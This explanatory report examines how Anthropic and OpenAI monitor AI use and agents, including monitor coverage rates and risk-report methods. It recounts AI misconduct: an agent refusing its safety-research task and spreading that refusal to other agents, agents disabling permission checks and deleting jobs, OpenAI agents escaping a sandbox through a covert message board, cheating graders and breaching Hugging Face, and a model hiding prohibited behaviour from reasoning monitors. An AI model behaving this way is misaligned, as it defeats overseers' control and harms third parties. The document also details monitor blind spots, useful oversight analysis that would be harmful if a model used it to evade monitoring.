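1. A small model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants. The answer is at most two sentences long and leaves out names and other identifying details.
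2. Another model converts each answer into a list of 768 numbers, so that answers with similar meanings get similar numbers. A standard algorithm, k-means, then sorts the conversations into clusters.
3. A larger model reads 50 random summaries from each cluster, along with 50 from just outside it for contrast, and writes a title and a two-sentence description.
4. The larger model arranges the clusters, which can number in the thousands, under broader headings.
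5. Analysts explore the result on a map or as a tree.

Tamkin and colleagues estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81. In one safety run, Clio found a large cluster of conversations from many accounts, all asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated, concluded that the accounts were working together, and removed them.

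Anthropic has also used Clio to look for weaknesses in its classifiers. A model rated each conversation from 1 to 5 by how concerning it was, and staff compared the average rating in each cluster with the share of conversations that the classifiers had flagged. The two measures mostly agreed (a correlation of 0.71), and staff examined the clusters where they didn't.

The classifiers flagged only 31% of a cluster of unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes, and they often missed translations of sexually explicit text. They also wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons creatures. Comparing the two measures gives staff some idea of where recall is low without a full set of known violations, but it doesn't reveal harms that both measures miss.

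### What the privacy thresholds cost

For research, Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. The paper doesn't give the minimum sizes. It also withholds the number of clusters, because an attacker could use that to work out how much coordinated activity would go unnoticed. Another model removes any cluster whose description contains private information.

Anthropic tested these protections on 5,000 conversations. An automated auditor found private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the final cluster descriptions. But the protections also hide any unusual kind of use that only a few people engage in, no matter how serious it is.

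For safety runs, Anthropic drops the minimum sizes and the privacy audit, and a small number of authorised staff can trace a result back to individual accounts. Rare events are still easy to miss, because the algorithm has to put every conversation in a cluster and usually groups an isolated one with more ordinary conversations.

If 20 conversations in a cluster of 2,000 involve something dangerous, there is about a 60% chance that none of their summaries is among the 50 used to write the title. Even if one is, the model is prompted to write a title that reflects most of the group. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse".

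Anthropic tested Clio's accuracy on both ordinary and concerning conversations. For the first two rows below, staff reviewed real conversations, and Anthropic's safety tools had already flagged the concerning ones. For the last row, Claude wrote conversations on known topics, and the test measured how often Clio put them under the right heading.

| Test | Ordinary conversations | Concerning conversations |
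|---|---|---|
| Summary accurate | 93% of 100 | 98% of 100 |
| Cluster title accurate | 99% of 100 clusters | 96% of 83 clusters |
| Conversation under the right heading | 94% of 19,476 | 84% of 19,488 |

The summaries' main fault was leaving out some of the user's requests in long conversations on several topics. The model usually kept the more harmful requests, which may explain why it did better on flagged conversations. The 98% figure is less informative about harms the safety tools missed, since the sample contained only what they had caught.

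In the last test, about one in six concerning conversations ended up under the wrong heading. Tamkin and colleagues attribute this partly to overlapping categories and to Claude's reluctance to write realistic harmful conversations for the test. The 18 concerning categories averaged nearly 1,100 conversations each, so the result shows how well Clio recovers common topics but is little evidence of how well it would recover a kind of misuse that occurs only three times.

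### Summarising agents since 2025

C# Corner's *Safeguarding Claude* reports that Anthropic still listed hierarchical summarization among its safeguards in August 2025, as a way to detect large-scale harms such as influence operations. Much of what Anthropic has published since then about summarizing activity at scale concerns Clio, which it renamed Anthropic Insights in August 2026.

In February 2026, Anthropic applied the tool to agents, using 998,481 tool calls from customers who build their own products on Claude. A model scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and Anthropic averaged the scores within clusters of similar calls. Most calls were low-risk, and only 0.8%, or about 8,000, appeared irreversible. Anthropic warned that such averages can obscure the riskiest and most autonomous deployments.

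The study also had a version of the click-farm problem. Anthropic can't reliably tell which calls belong to the same agent session, so it had to analyse each call in isolation. Harmless-looking calls that together amount to an attack would each get a low score. Claude Code doesn't have this problem because Anthropic runs it and can follow a session from start to finish. A later study by Anthropic covered about 400,000 Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026.

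One of the riskiest clusters in the February study involved backdoors for stealing API keys (the credentials that programs use to access a service), disguised as ordinary software features. Anthropic believes many such cases were tests rather than real attacks, but its privacy rules prevented the researchers from reading the underlying data to check. A Safeguards reviewer with a usage summary could have followed a citation to the original interaction. An executive who receives only the cluster's title and average score can't tell from the study whether anyone was stealing keys.

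In spring 2026, Anthropic let three outside groups, at Stanford, Oxford and the evaluation organisation METR, design their own studies with the tool, each on about 250,000 conversations. According to Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, a badly worded question can produce misleading categories, and these errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the conversations. The groups first tried their questions on a public set of chats where they could check the answers, but some questions that worked there produced misleading categories on real Claude traffic.

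Anthropic's guidance for these groups, *Appendix to "Enabling independent research on how people use Claude"* (2026), is more open about the tool's errors than the 2024 paper. It explains that when the model is asked to identify a problem in every conversation, it will find one, however small. The prompt for cluster titles also slightly favours names that describe harm, so ordinary legal guidance can be labelled "uncredentialed legal advice" and a correct answer without caveats can be labelled "overconfidence". A list of cluster titles can therefore exaggerate mild, common behaviour while omitting rare, serious events.

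In the guidance, Anthropic also says nobody should cite the older accuracy figures for clusters about how the model behaved or how the user felt, because it measured them on questions about a conversation's topic. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters, so a cluster can grow between two quarterly reports without any change in use. Anthropic recommends measuring how common something is by sorting conversations into fixed categories, and using the clusters only to describe what those categories contain. Each conversation also goes into a single cluster, although roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai cover more than one topic.

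Privacy concerns are likely to make the research version less detailed. Testers at Imperial College London could not identify any users from the clusters in the pilot, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. Anthropic plans to raise the minimum number of users per cluster substantially in future studies, which will remove more of the rare patterns.

In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio and found that an attacker could recover private medical details from up to 65% of targeted synthetic chats, often without the automated privacy audit detecting it. Anthropic told the researchers that it recognized the general risk, but its guidance calls this kind of attack extremely difficult in practice.

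*Hodoscope* (2026) summarises individual actions instead of whole sessions, then compares groups of agents to find actions that are unusually common in one of them. This can reveal misbehaviour that nobody defined in advance. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) cites a finding by Arike and colleagues that monitors often do better when given less information, so a shorter record doesn't necessarily make detection worse.

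The public gets a much smaller selection. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic chose the most notable and novel cases and states that they "aren't typical misuse". As with OpenAI's six misalignment cases, there is no total from which to calculate a rate.

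## Anthropic's internal agent monitoring and its risk reports

Anthropic also monitors its own employees' use of Claude. Employees use Claude agents for coding, data generation and research, and some of those agents run on sensitive computing clusters that customers can't reach. The monitors' findings feed into a Risk Report, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026). The second report, published on 14 August 2026, is 186 pages long. Most press coverage reduced it to a single change, the rise in the misalignment rating from "very low" to "low".

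### What the monitors read

Two language models monitor the agents offline, reading records after the event, so they cannot block anything. Claude Opus 4.6 reads only the agent's output. Opus 4.8 also reads the prompt, so it can compare what the agent did with what it was asked to do. The coverage rates below come from ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's reading of the risk report. The last column, calculated from those rates, gives the chance that the monitor reads at least one of 20 calls to the model if it selects each call independently.

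| Internal traffic | Monitor reads | Coverage | Chance of reading at least one of 20 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs with reasoning text, from common agent software | Output only | 100% | 100% |
| Outputs with reasoning text and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% | 64% |
| Tool calls with real effects, from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% | 99.7% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% | 3.9% |
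| Everything else | Prompt and output | 0.02%, inconsistently | 0.4% |

The rates differ by a factor of 5,000, so a company-wide average would be a poor guide to any one kind of traffic. At 25%, the monitor will almost certainly read at least one call from an agent that misbehaves over 20 calls. At 0.2%, it would take about 350 such calls to give the monitor an even chance of reading one.

Long agent runs probably get better coverage than these rates suggest. An agent's prompt usually contains the earlier steps of its task, so monitoring a single late call can cover much of what came before. This may be why roughly half of the text from agent software reaches the second monitor at some point.

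A second-stage pipeline then filters out false positives, leaving about 50 trajectories a week for review by AI control researchers, who work on containing models that might be misaligned. At that pace, they would have read about 1,000 trajectories between the first Risk Report on 24 February and 15 July, the last day the second one covers. The filter can also discard real problems, which adds another factor to the multiplication in the worked example.

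### Problems that surfaced some other way

Anthropic does not monitor some internal AI use at all. ai.rud.is describes an incident in which an employee whose AI use Anthropic did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Following outdated instructions, the agent launched other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic found out about the agents because of the deletion. It believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to confirm this. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the permission bypass, although offline monitoring still does not cover every employee.

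In another case, the record existed for three days before anyone looked at it. Anthropic had assigned several Claude agents a safety-research task that involved finding training data with hidden harmful effects. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* (2026), one agent became concerned that the task amounted to getting around safety monitoring. It decided to stop looking for new techniques and only refine existing ones, and wrote this decision in the agents' shared notebook. Other agents read the note and did the same.

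The researchers were following the work mainly through automated scores and summaries, which still looked normal. They opened the notebook only when someone noticed that progress was slower than expected. Nobody was harmed, and whether the agent made a bad choice is debatable. But the explanation was written in plain text in the agents' notebook, and the scores did not reflect it. An agent that kept its reasons out of the notebook would have been much harder to catch.

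The same post describes a problem that could lower the monitors' recall. On several occasions, the software that scores models during training had access to their private reasoning, which rewards a model for writing reasoning that scores well. In the affected training, this happened in up to 5.1% of cases for Claude Mythos Preview and between 0.2% and 2.7% for other models. Mythos Preview was noticeably better at hiding prohibited behaviour from monitors that read its reasoning, but it was also much more capable than its predecessors, so the scorer's access may not be the cause.

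Monitoring had a larger gap in cybersecurity evaluations. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. The models were being tested without cyber safeguards, and a misconfigured third-party environment let them reach the internet. The AI commentator thezvi objects in *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) that models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and that Anthropic noticed only in a retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI.

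ai.rud.is places the incidents on the traffic sampled at 0.2%. If both commentators are right, low coverage cannot be the whole explanation, because 0.2% of 141,006 is still about 280. The monitor would have read something from a few hundred of these cases without anyone learning that the test environment was open. The three break-ins themselves were rare enough for a 0.2% sample to miss.

### How the evidence becomes one word

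The August report rates four risks: misalignment in high-stakes settings, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons of both novel and known types. Internal monitoring matters most for the misalignment rating. Anthropic lists eight ways in which a misaligned model could contribute to a catastrophe, such as sabotaging safety research or copying itself to outside computers. It then considers misalignment of three kinds: kinds it already knows about, unknown kinds that would show up in many situations, and unknown kinds that would show up only in particular contexts. The risk from each is a product:

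expected unprevented harm = probability that it exists × harm if it exists × share of that harm that safeguards fail to prevent

Anthropic rates these factors with words such as "low" and "somewhat low" instead of numbers, so they can't be multiplied. The ratings depend on a chain of argued claims. The most important is that Claude models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to undermine oversight without leaving evidence. Anthropic accepts that if this claim is false, many of the others also fail.

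Monitoring supports two of the three factors. Anthropic considers severe misalignment unlikely because its monitors have found none, and it expects the monitors to catch most of the harm if such misalignment does exist. thezvi points out that these two arguments are connected. If a model is severely misaligned across many situations and Anthropic does not know, the monitors have already failed to detect it and will probably fail to prevent the harm too.

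Suppose, for illustration, that the probability of such misalignment is 1% and monitoring would normally prevent 90% of the harm. The product of the two factors is then 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001. If monitoring that has already missed the problem would prevent only 20% of the harm, the product is 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.008, eight times higher. Anthropic partly accepts this point, since it claims only that safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent such harm.

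For other kinds of misalignment, Anthropic argues that a model would have to try many times before it caused a catastrophe, that many of these attempts would occur in monitored traffic, and that staff would notice at least one. This argument is reasonable where monitoring covers 25% or 100% of traffic. It is much weaker at 0.2%, where a model could make hundreds of calls without any being monitored. It also assumes that the monitor would detect an attempt in the traffic it covers.

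Anthropic says its arguments "likely still support a designation of 'very low'", the rating it gave in February. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the company chose "low" instead because recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations had made it less certain. The decision "was genuinely contested inside the company", with senior people on both sides. That detail comes from a review of the draft by Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic had given access to internal documents, Slack channels and code. A reader who sees only "low" would not know that Anthropic's arguments likely supported a lower rating or that senior staff disagreed about the decision.

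The scale is also too coarse to show most changes. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), a practice run for the current series, rated the risk from the models of summer 2025 as "very low, but not fully negligible". In April 2026, Anthropic also rated the risk from Mythos Preview as very low, although the model was far more capable and Anthropic considered its risk higher than that of earlier models.

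A risk rating can be miscopied even within a single document. On 25 June 2026, Anthropic corrected the system card for Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the document that describes the models' abilities and risks (Anthropic, 2026). The executive summary had given the alignment risk as "low", while the body gave it as "very low", so anyone who read only the summary before the correction had the wrong rating. Seven weeks later, Anthropic deliberately raised its misalignment rating to "low".

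Comparing ratings over time is even harder when the definitions change. Anthropic's threshold for novel biological and chemical weapons used to apply to AI that could "significantly help" an attacker. In May 2026, Anthropic changed it to apply to AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic said the change was meant to track the danger more closely, and thezvi considers substitution a reasonable main scenario but worries about looking only at that one. The August report concludes that Anthropic's models may give relevant attackers significant uplift but do not meet the new threshold.

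### What a month's delay leaves out

The August report covers events up to 15 July, 30 days before publication. This is a considerable improvement on the 69-day gap for the pilot report, which Anthropic (2025) based largely on evidence up to 20 August 2025 and released on 28 October. Writing, reviewing and redacting a document of this length takes time, and a fixed cut-off lets reviewers work from a stable set of facts.

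A month is still a long time in AI development in 2026. The assessment did not cover Claude Opus 5, which came out after the 15 July cut-off. The disclosures that changed the misalignment rating also came after that date. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) dates the disclosure of three incidents in its own evaluations to 30 July, and of one at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, to 4 August.

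AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access without the model's usual cyber safeguards. Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran one challenge 122 times with several models. In ten of those runs, models took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real targets on the internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5. Anthropic changed its main rating partly because of these events, although they fell outside the period the report covers and Anthropic had not yet reviewed the transcripts when it published the report.

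Using the later events was surely better than ignoring them, but the report includes only some of the events after the cut-off. If it mentions no incident from late July, a reader cannot conclude that none happened.

The delay and the gap between reports add up. If a report comes out every six months and its evidence is a month old on publication, that evidence will be seven months old when the next report replaces it. Anthropic can publish updates on individual models in between, as it did for Mythos Preview in April. Those updates help with a new model, but may not cover a change in how staff use an old one or a monitor that has stopped working.

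### Approval and redaction

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) governs these reports and was in version 3.4 by August, its fifth version since February. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the first of these, version 3.0, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust both had to approve a report if Anthropic's decision to proceed rested partly on marginal risk, the risk Anthropic adds to what other developers already create. This requirement applied when the argument depended most on judgement. A company can more easily justify a dangerous model by pointing to its competitors than by showing that the model is safe.

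The Trust gained further powers on 29 April 2026. Version 3.2 lets it request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers, and requires Anthropic to brief it regularly (Anthropic, 2026). These briefings are among the few regular reports to an AI company's overseers that a public policy requires. The Trust did not request an external review of the August report. thezvi wants it to request one next time, which seems sensible given how much the first two reports missed.

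Anthropic redacts parts of its risk reports before publication, which condenses the information further. In the 2025 pilot, it said it removed text that would directly increase the risk of misuse, or that would reveal commercially sensitive information without enough public benefit to justify it. Anthropic's technical employees, its internal reviewers and METR could still read all the redacted text, and Anthropic asked the internal reviewers and METR whether the redactions were appropriate.

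Redaction differs from the earlier stages because the fuller record still exists and someone has chosen which passages to remove, so the losses are far from random. The August report acknowledges that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, but describes them only in the unredacted version to keep them out of search engines and training data. That is a good reason to redact them, but it also means that the passages most likely to change a reader's view of the monitors are the most likely to be removed.

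Some redactions tell readers little about what was removed. The August report lists ten controls that protect the models' weights (the files that make up a trained model), and Anthropic redacted caveats on six of them without indicating which six. In the February report's table of contents, Anthropic replaced the title of one appendix with "Appendix redacted".

Anthropic also removed an entire incident from the August report. The review by Mythos 5 judged the incident to be among the most informative about how well aligned the models are, and argued that Anthropic could have published an abstracted version. It also found one section "more reassuring than the full record supports". Anthropic called the criticisms fair and printed them, but did not revise the text, citing a lack of time. An AI model's review of its own developer is weak evidence of independence, as the review acknowledges,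 but it was useful here because Mythos 5 had seen the material Anthropic removed.

### Eleven months of contractor traffic without classifiers

The most serious gap described in the August report was outside agent monitoring. Since May 2025, Anthropic has deployed models with classifiers that block help with biological weapons. Until April 2026, these classifiers did not run on any traffic from its human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to the models and rate the answers. Roughly 50,000 people had access and generated about 133 million exchanges. Most could hold open-ended conversations. Outside vendors vetted them, and Anthropic says many of these vendors could not have screened out even the less sophisticated attackers the classifiers are meant to stop.

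The cause was a setting that Anthropic had meant only for internal use. It switched off both the blocking and the log of what the classifiers would have flagged, so reviewers received no alerts from these platforms for eleven months. In the terms of the worked example, coverage was zero, so a count of zero alerts was compatible with any number of real events.

The February Risk Report could not have shown the gap either. Anthropic now writes that the report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface". The report listed the places where misuse might occur, omitted these platforms, and rated the risk from known types of weapons as "very low". Even an accurate summary of the monitoring data would have omitted the platforms. In August, Anthropic corrected the rating to "low".

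Neither The Next Web nor ai.rud.is explains how Anthropic noticed the gap. In April 2026, the month the gap closed, someone outside the company reported a different problem on the same platforms. A few contractors had exploited a flaw to get an API key and had used models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview for about two weeks, again without the blocking biological classifiers. One investigation may have led to the other, but this is a guess based on the dates.

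After discovering the gap, Anthropic had to review the stored conversations. It ran Claude Sonnet 5 on every message that a person had sent during the eleven months, with a prompt to flag harmful biological content.

| Step in the retrospective review | Transcripts |
|---|---|
| Flagged as high risk | 1,197 |
| From Anthropic's own teams | 757 |
| From deliberate red-teaming by others | 378 |
| Remaining | 62 |
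| Read by staff | All 62, plus 30 of the red-teaming transcripts |

Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, though a handful could have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk. It reasons that most of the conversations were short, while serious help with a biological weapon would take repeated exchanges over weeks.

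This is fairly reassuring about the 62, but less so about the red-teaming transcripts, because a real attacker among the red-teamers would look much like the others. Anthropic notes that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a red-teaming job at one of its vendors. Staff read only 30 of the 378 transcripts in this group. By the rule of three, finding no misuse in 30 is compatible with misuse in up to about 10% of the group, or 38 transcripts.

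The review also depends on Sonnet 5's recall, which staff cannot measure from the flagged transcripts alone. They could estimate it by planting known examples among the conversations and counting how many Sonnet 5 caught. This method takes little effort and would also have exposed the original fault, since a planted example would have produced no alert.

According to The Next Web, the discovery also made Anthropic think it more likely that other such gaps remain undiscovered. This seems right, because the alert count had not revealed the problem. A company can guard against such failures by listing every route to its models and checking that each produces monitoring records. A busy route with no records needs investigation even if there are no alerts.

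### What outside reviewers could check

METR has reviewed several of Anthropic's reports, including material that the public has not seen. For the 2025 pilot, METR (2025) received redacted and unredacted drafts and obtained further evidence in writing and in conversation. Both the report and the review went through several revisions as a result. For the February 2026 report on sabotage risk from Opus 4.6, METR (2026) saw five passages that Anthropic had redacted from the public version.

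METR also reviewed the February Risk Report's section on automated AI research. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) lists the private evidence, which included Anthropic's internal review of the report and some results from Anthropic's monitoring for signs that AI was speeding up research. On 8 May, METR published two versions of its review, one covering the report as METR first received it and one anticipating Anthropic's changes. By then the February report was more than ten weeks old, and Anthropic had already announced Mythos Preview.

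These reviews can catch a weak argument or an unjustified redaction. They are less suited to finding problems that Anthropic itself does not know about, because METR mostly worked from documents Anthropic had prepared. The reviews also covered only sabotage and automated research, so METR was not checking for the missing biological classifiers, even though the gap was open when the pilot and both February reports came out.

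METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 made a wider comparison, drawing on private evidence from four companies and describing 44 incidents. Evidence from several developers can show whether a failure is limited to one company or common across the industry, which no company can establish from its own logs. Similarly, Anthropic disclosed the contractor gap in the hope that other developers would check their own systems for the same fault. When The Next Web covered the August report, no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards.

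METR came closest to the telemetry when it tested the monitors directly. According to ai.rud.is, a METR staff member spent three weeks in February and March 2026 attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring pipeline and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Anthropic has fixed some of them.

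## OpenAI's warning signs before the Hugging Face intrusion

In March 2026, OpenAI published figures from a monitor that reviews the work of its internal coding agents. Over five months, the monitor had processed tens of millions of trajectories and raised about 1,000 moderate-severity alerts, or fewer than one per 10,000 trajectories. It had raised none at the highest severity. A leader who saw these figures that spring had good reason to feel reassured about those agents.

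Four months later, a different group of OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face while taking a cybersecurity test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says that before the incident, OpenAI's monitors covered many of its largest training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but "did not run on the evaluations in this incident". By the rule of three, finding zero events in ten million trajectories suggests a true rate of at most about 3 in 10 million. That limit covers only events the monitor can recognise in the traffic it reads, so it does not apply to the cybersecurity test.

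The March figures were probably accurate when OpenAI published them, since the earliest sign of trouble its investigators later found dates from 20 April, when an agent wrote a stray file to an internal service. But anyone still relying on the figures in June would have needed to know that they covered only coding agents and that OpenAI had since begun training several new research models.

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. To see the models' full abilities, OpenAI switched off the safeguards it uses for customers and relied on a sandbox, an isolated environment meant to keep the agents off the internet. The agents with the fewest restrictions therefore also had the least monitoring of their reasoning.

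### Who knew what between May and July

On 12 May, an agent in training left the first message between agents, a seemingly trivial request for a file it needed but could not reach. It posted the note in an internal service that supplies software packages: "Agent seeks [filename]; upload if found!" Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the service became a message board for agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart. They posted with shared login details that OpenAI had given them for ordinary use, so using the board did not itself require a break-in.

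By 26 May, agents had also found a way to reach the internet through the same service. An internal team noticed both the message board and the forbidden internet access around then. The table lists the signals from then on, using the dates in OpenAI's technical report. The last column counts calendar days from 11 July, when the agents first obtained secrets from Hugging Face's servers.

| Date | What came to light | Who had the information | What they did | Days from the breach |
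|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | Message board and forbidden internet access | An internal team | Not public; the agents kept their access | 46 before |
| 27 June | Agents scanning the research network | Security responders | Traced it to an ExploitGym run; on-call staff advised that stopping was not required | 14 before |
| 5 July | Administrator-level compromise of the package service | Responders and the leaders in charge of incident response | Rebuilt the service; evaluations resumed on 7 July | 6 before |
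| 16 July | Hugging Face's public notice of an attack | Anyone who read it | Asked Hugging Face the next day whether OpenAI's own data was affected | 5 after |
| 19 July | Unusual use of internal credentials | Security responders | Began stopping the evaluation that day | 8 after |
| 20 July | Evidence linking the agents to the attack | OpenAI and Hugging Face | Informed Hugging Face and started containment | 9 after |

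The 27 June alert was probably the best chance to prevent the attack. A security tool flagged the scanning, and responders correctly traced it to agents that were using the package service to post messages to each other and to reach other parts of the network. Detection, triage and human review had all worked, but the on-call staff then advised that the run could continue.

OpenAI has not published the on-call staff's reasoning. ExploitGym asks agents to hack, so the scanning may have looked like agents attempting the test too aggressively. OpenAI saw models escape in late May, and the advice about the evaluation came a month later. It is unclear whether the on-call staff knew about the earlier sighting. The Next Web's summary of the report merges the two events, describing OpenAI as seeing the escape and letting the evaluation run.

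Late on 4 July, heavy traffic from the agents crashed the package service. Responders investigating the crash found that the agents had gained administrator-level control. The responders took the service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detection and response did not know about the message board or the significance of the agents' communication. Responders had identified the board eight days earlier, and the internal team had seen it about 40 days earlier.

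Responders rebuilt the service, which wiped the agents' message board as a side effect. They had closed one route to administrator control but had not dealt with the agents' tendency to look for such routes and share them. The rebuilt service came online at 01:16 UTC on 6 July. Agents were back on the internet 47 hours later, and they had a new message board by the afternoon of 8 July.

In the worked example, the executives' page included every event that a reviewer had confirmed. At OpenAI, people recognised the problem twice, but the leaders handling the next incident still did not know about it. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that anyone withheld the bad news from their superiors.

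A more likely explanation is that the behaviour did not fit an existing category. OpenAI says in *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* that it first understood the incident mainly as a security issue. A security team would ask how an intruder got in and then close that route, while alignment researchers would be more likely to ask why agents working on separate tasks had started to cooperate. The technical report acknowledges that such behaviour does not always fit the usual safety or security categories, and that recognising it may take specialists from several teams.

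The delay also affected what the models learned. The research model that drove most of the attack was trained while the board and the internet access existed. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded cheating and probing of the surrounding systems, which may have made the model more likely to do the same in the cybersecurity test. Stopping in late May could have closed the model's routes to the internet and also changed the model itself.

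### How OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents

Hugging Face published its notice on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected its data. OpenAI did not yet know that its own agents might be responsible.

At 12:03 UTC on 19 July, OpenAI's security tool raised an alert about internal credentials, which responders later traced to ExploitGym. On 20 July, the responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored outside the company. Hugging Face confirmed it had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and that an OpenAI server name had appeared in its own investigation. OpenAI announced its involvement on 21 July. It stopped all training and use of the main research model on 25 July, 60 days after the internal team's sighting.

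The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only after Hugging Face informed it of the attack. OpenAI's own account is that its alert started the investigation and that it told Hugging Face about its agents. The public notice and Hugging Face's records helped, so the two accounts do not differ much. Whichever is right, people inside OpenAI had seen agents get past their restrictions in May.

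In Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026), chief executive Sam Altman says he learned the scale of the incident when a member of the security team messaged him that they had seen nothing like it in their career. He seems to have got this first impression from one alarmed employee rather than from a regular report. Once OpenAI had established the scope, the response teams reported regularly to executives, and Altman says the company moved a quarter of its product engineers to security work.

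### A flat rate while the behaviour got worse

After the attack, OpenAI used its monitors to search old records from one of the training runs that had contributed to the research model, and published the results as two charts. One shows that the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly flat, while the other shows a sharp rise in the more serious kinds, such as sharing data that agents were not supposed to share.

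Both charts can be correct because serious cases were a small part of the total. OpenAI had to enlarge the vertical scale on the right-hand chart to make them visible. As a made-up example, an early stretch of training might contain 1,000 unauthorised messages per million runs, of which 10 are serious. Later the total is still 1,000, but 100 are serious, a tenfold increase. Even if the number of less serious messages had stayed at 990, the total would have risen only 9%, which an executive could easily mistake for noise.

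An alarm set on the total would never have gone off. Reporting serious cases separately would have shown the rise, if someone had defined "serious" suitably beforehand. The March figures separated moderate alerts from severe ones, so OpenAI was already doing this for coding agents.

The charts cover only one training run, and OpenAI produced them after improving its monitors' recall for the behaviour seen in the attack. Nobody appears to have had them in June, so they show what a well-designed report could have revealed, not what leaders ignored.

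Evaluation scores would have been no better as a warning. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and some of these may be impossible. Tasks from this group made up 93% of those the agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as any other task. A results page would have listed each one only as a failure, without showing what the agents had tried.

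During the attack, most of the agents involved already had the correct answer to their task, which they had found by cheating. They continued because they wrongly believed the grading program would also check how they had found it. OpenAI's version did not check this, so breaking into Hugging Face did not raise their scores. Someone watching only the scores could have mistaken the cheating for skill and would not have known about the days spent on the intrusion.

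### How the new rules would have applied

The events of 19 July give some idea of what OpenAI's new 30-minute rule, which requires a pause after a severe alert unless the alert proves to be a false positive, could achieve.

Responders began stopping the ExploitGym runs at 17:37 UTC, 5 hours and 34 minutes after the alert. By then, agents had stolen more credentials, read 956 stored secrets and gained administrator control of a research cluster. The secrets included credentials for the security tool that had raised the alert. The first of these thefts appears in the timeline at 14:43. If notification had taken the full 30 minutes that OpenAI now allows, and responders had taken another 30 to decide, they would have paused the runs at 13:03, an hour and 40 minutes before the first theft. This assumes that someone would have rated the alert severe enough to page responders, which is uncertain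 because nobody had yet connected the alert to the agents.

The rule might also have stopped the run on 27 June. Responders that day had confirmed that the scanning was real and found its source, so the alert was not a false positive and the rule, read literally, would have required a pause. But staff could still treat real activity as harmless because a hacking test is supposed to involve hacking, or rate the alert too low for the rule to apply.

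OpenAI therefore also needs the severity-based triggers it was developing in August, which will set a required response for each severity level. The behaviour the internal team saw in late May would have met two of the conditions, because agents tried to get around a boundary and coordinated without authorisation. The triggers also cover getting past another company's security controls, as the agents did in July. OpenAI plans separate thresholds for training runs, which will determine whether it contains a problem immediately, fixes it during the run or fixes it before the next one.

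The company also plans to specify which teams must join a response and who can make the main decisions, from pausing a run to approving a restart. The power to approve restarts might have mattered most on 7 July. If an alignment researcher had needed to approve the restart, she would have had a reason to ask what the agents had been doing on the package service, and someone might have mentioned the message board. OpenAI's August report lists the decisions but does not say which people or roles will make them.

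OpenAI is also building a system that automatically ends an evaluation if the people paged do not respond quickly. Since September, any employee has been able to flag a suspected incident to the safety and alignment teams, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Discloses Six New AI Safety Incidents, Says Report*. A team that noticed something like the message board today could report it to those specialists even if on-call staff saw no need to stop.

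### Would the current monitors have prevented the attack?

In August, OpenAI claimed that its current monitoring, had it been running at the time, would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI gave more detail in October. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that OpenAI had replayed the recorded activity with its new monitors. In the replay, the monitors alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the breach. OpenAI believes this would have given responders time to intervene.

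The claim is plausible because the agents often described their plans openly in their reasoning, and agents on the message board called themselves a "swarm". A monitor that reads reasoning should be able to catch behaviour this explicit, and the lack of one in the evaluations was a serious gap. OpenAI has now closed much of that gap by monitoring every reinforcement learning run and evaluation of models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra, its flagship, and most work involving somewhat weaker models.

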